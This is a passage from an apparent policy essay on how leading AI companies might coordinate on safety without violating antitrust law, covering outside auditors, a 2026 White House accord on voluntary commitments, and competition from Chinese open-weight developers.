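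Altman therefore has a reasonable case that much safety work need not wait. Companies can publish test results or share warnings about a dangerous flaw without agreeing to produce less. Amodei's request for a waiver makes more sense for talks about pace. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which conversations are legally safe without giving the companies permission to collude. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption.

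Outside checks would make self-dealing harder. The Rupture Brief observes that neither of OpenAI's November essays provides for them, while Kaplan's reply discusses evaluators who work inside the companies. An outside evaluator could choose the test code, calculate the loss and report whether a company had crossed the limit. But honest measurement doesn't help a newcomer if the incumbents set the limit to suit themselves. Someone without a stake in the market would have to set it, after hearing from small developers and customers.

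A government could do that, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed something similar in September, calling for national and international standards and common measurements. A legal limit would also avoid the problem of a private agreement. But the companies would still lobby over the details, and the secret framework of 2026 is a poor model for limiting that lobbying.

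### The White House accord

On 29 September the leading companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

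Audits could still be useful, because an auditor who can inspect a company's records could later verify how many instances it runs or how much compute they use, which would be much harder for an outsider. But an auditor whom the company hires and can replace has some reason to be lenient. A newcomer does not have to join the accord, though it may have to pay for an audit anyway if big customers start to expect one.

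The accord does not give the companies an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs in *Buist* argue that only Congress or an agency with the proper powers could have shielded the alleged slowdown from antitrust liability, and a voluntary promise to hire auditors has the backing of neither. But agreeing to hire auditors carries much less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to improve a product.

### Chinese developers

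All six companies are American. No Chinese developer appears to have joined the accord or accepted OpenAI's proposed limits, and the June order depends on developers cooperating with the American government. Chinese companies can keep publishing open-weight models that anyone may copy. RANE warned in June that American release controls could help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models.

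A short delay probably makes little difference, since the best open-weight Chinese models are months behind. A ceiling that bound only American companies would be more serious. If they stopped for a year, Chinese developers could overtake them, and the American companies would press to raise the ceiling whether or not their safeguards were ready.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computation used in training, ban dangerous AI research, and verify compliance by tracking chips and checking what the chips were used for. These rules would bind Chinese developers if China signed. But the agreement would preserve access to current, safe AI systems, so a company that already had a good digital worker could go on copying it, while a latecomer might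 not be allowed to train a better one.
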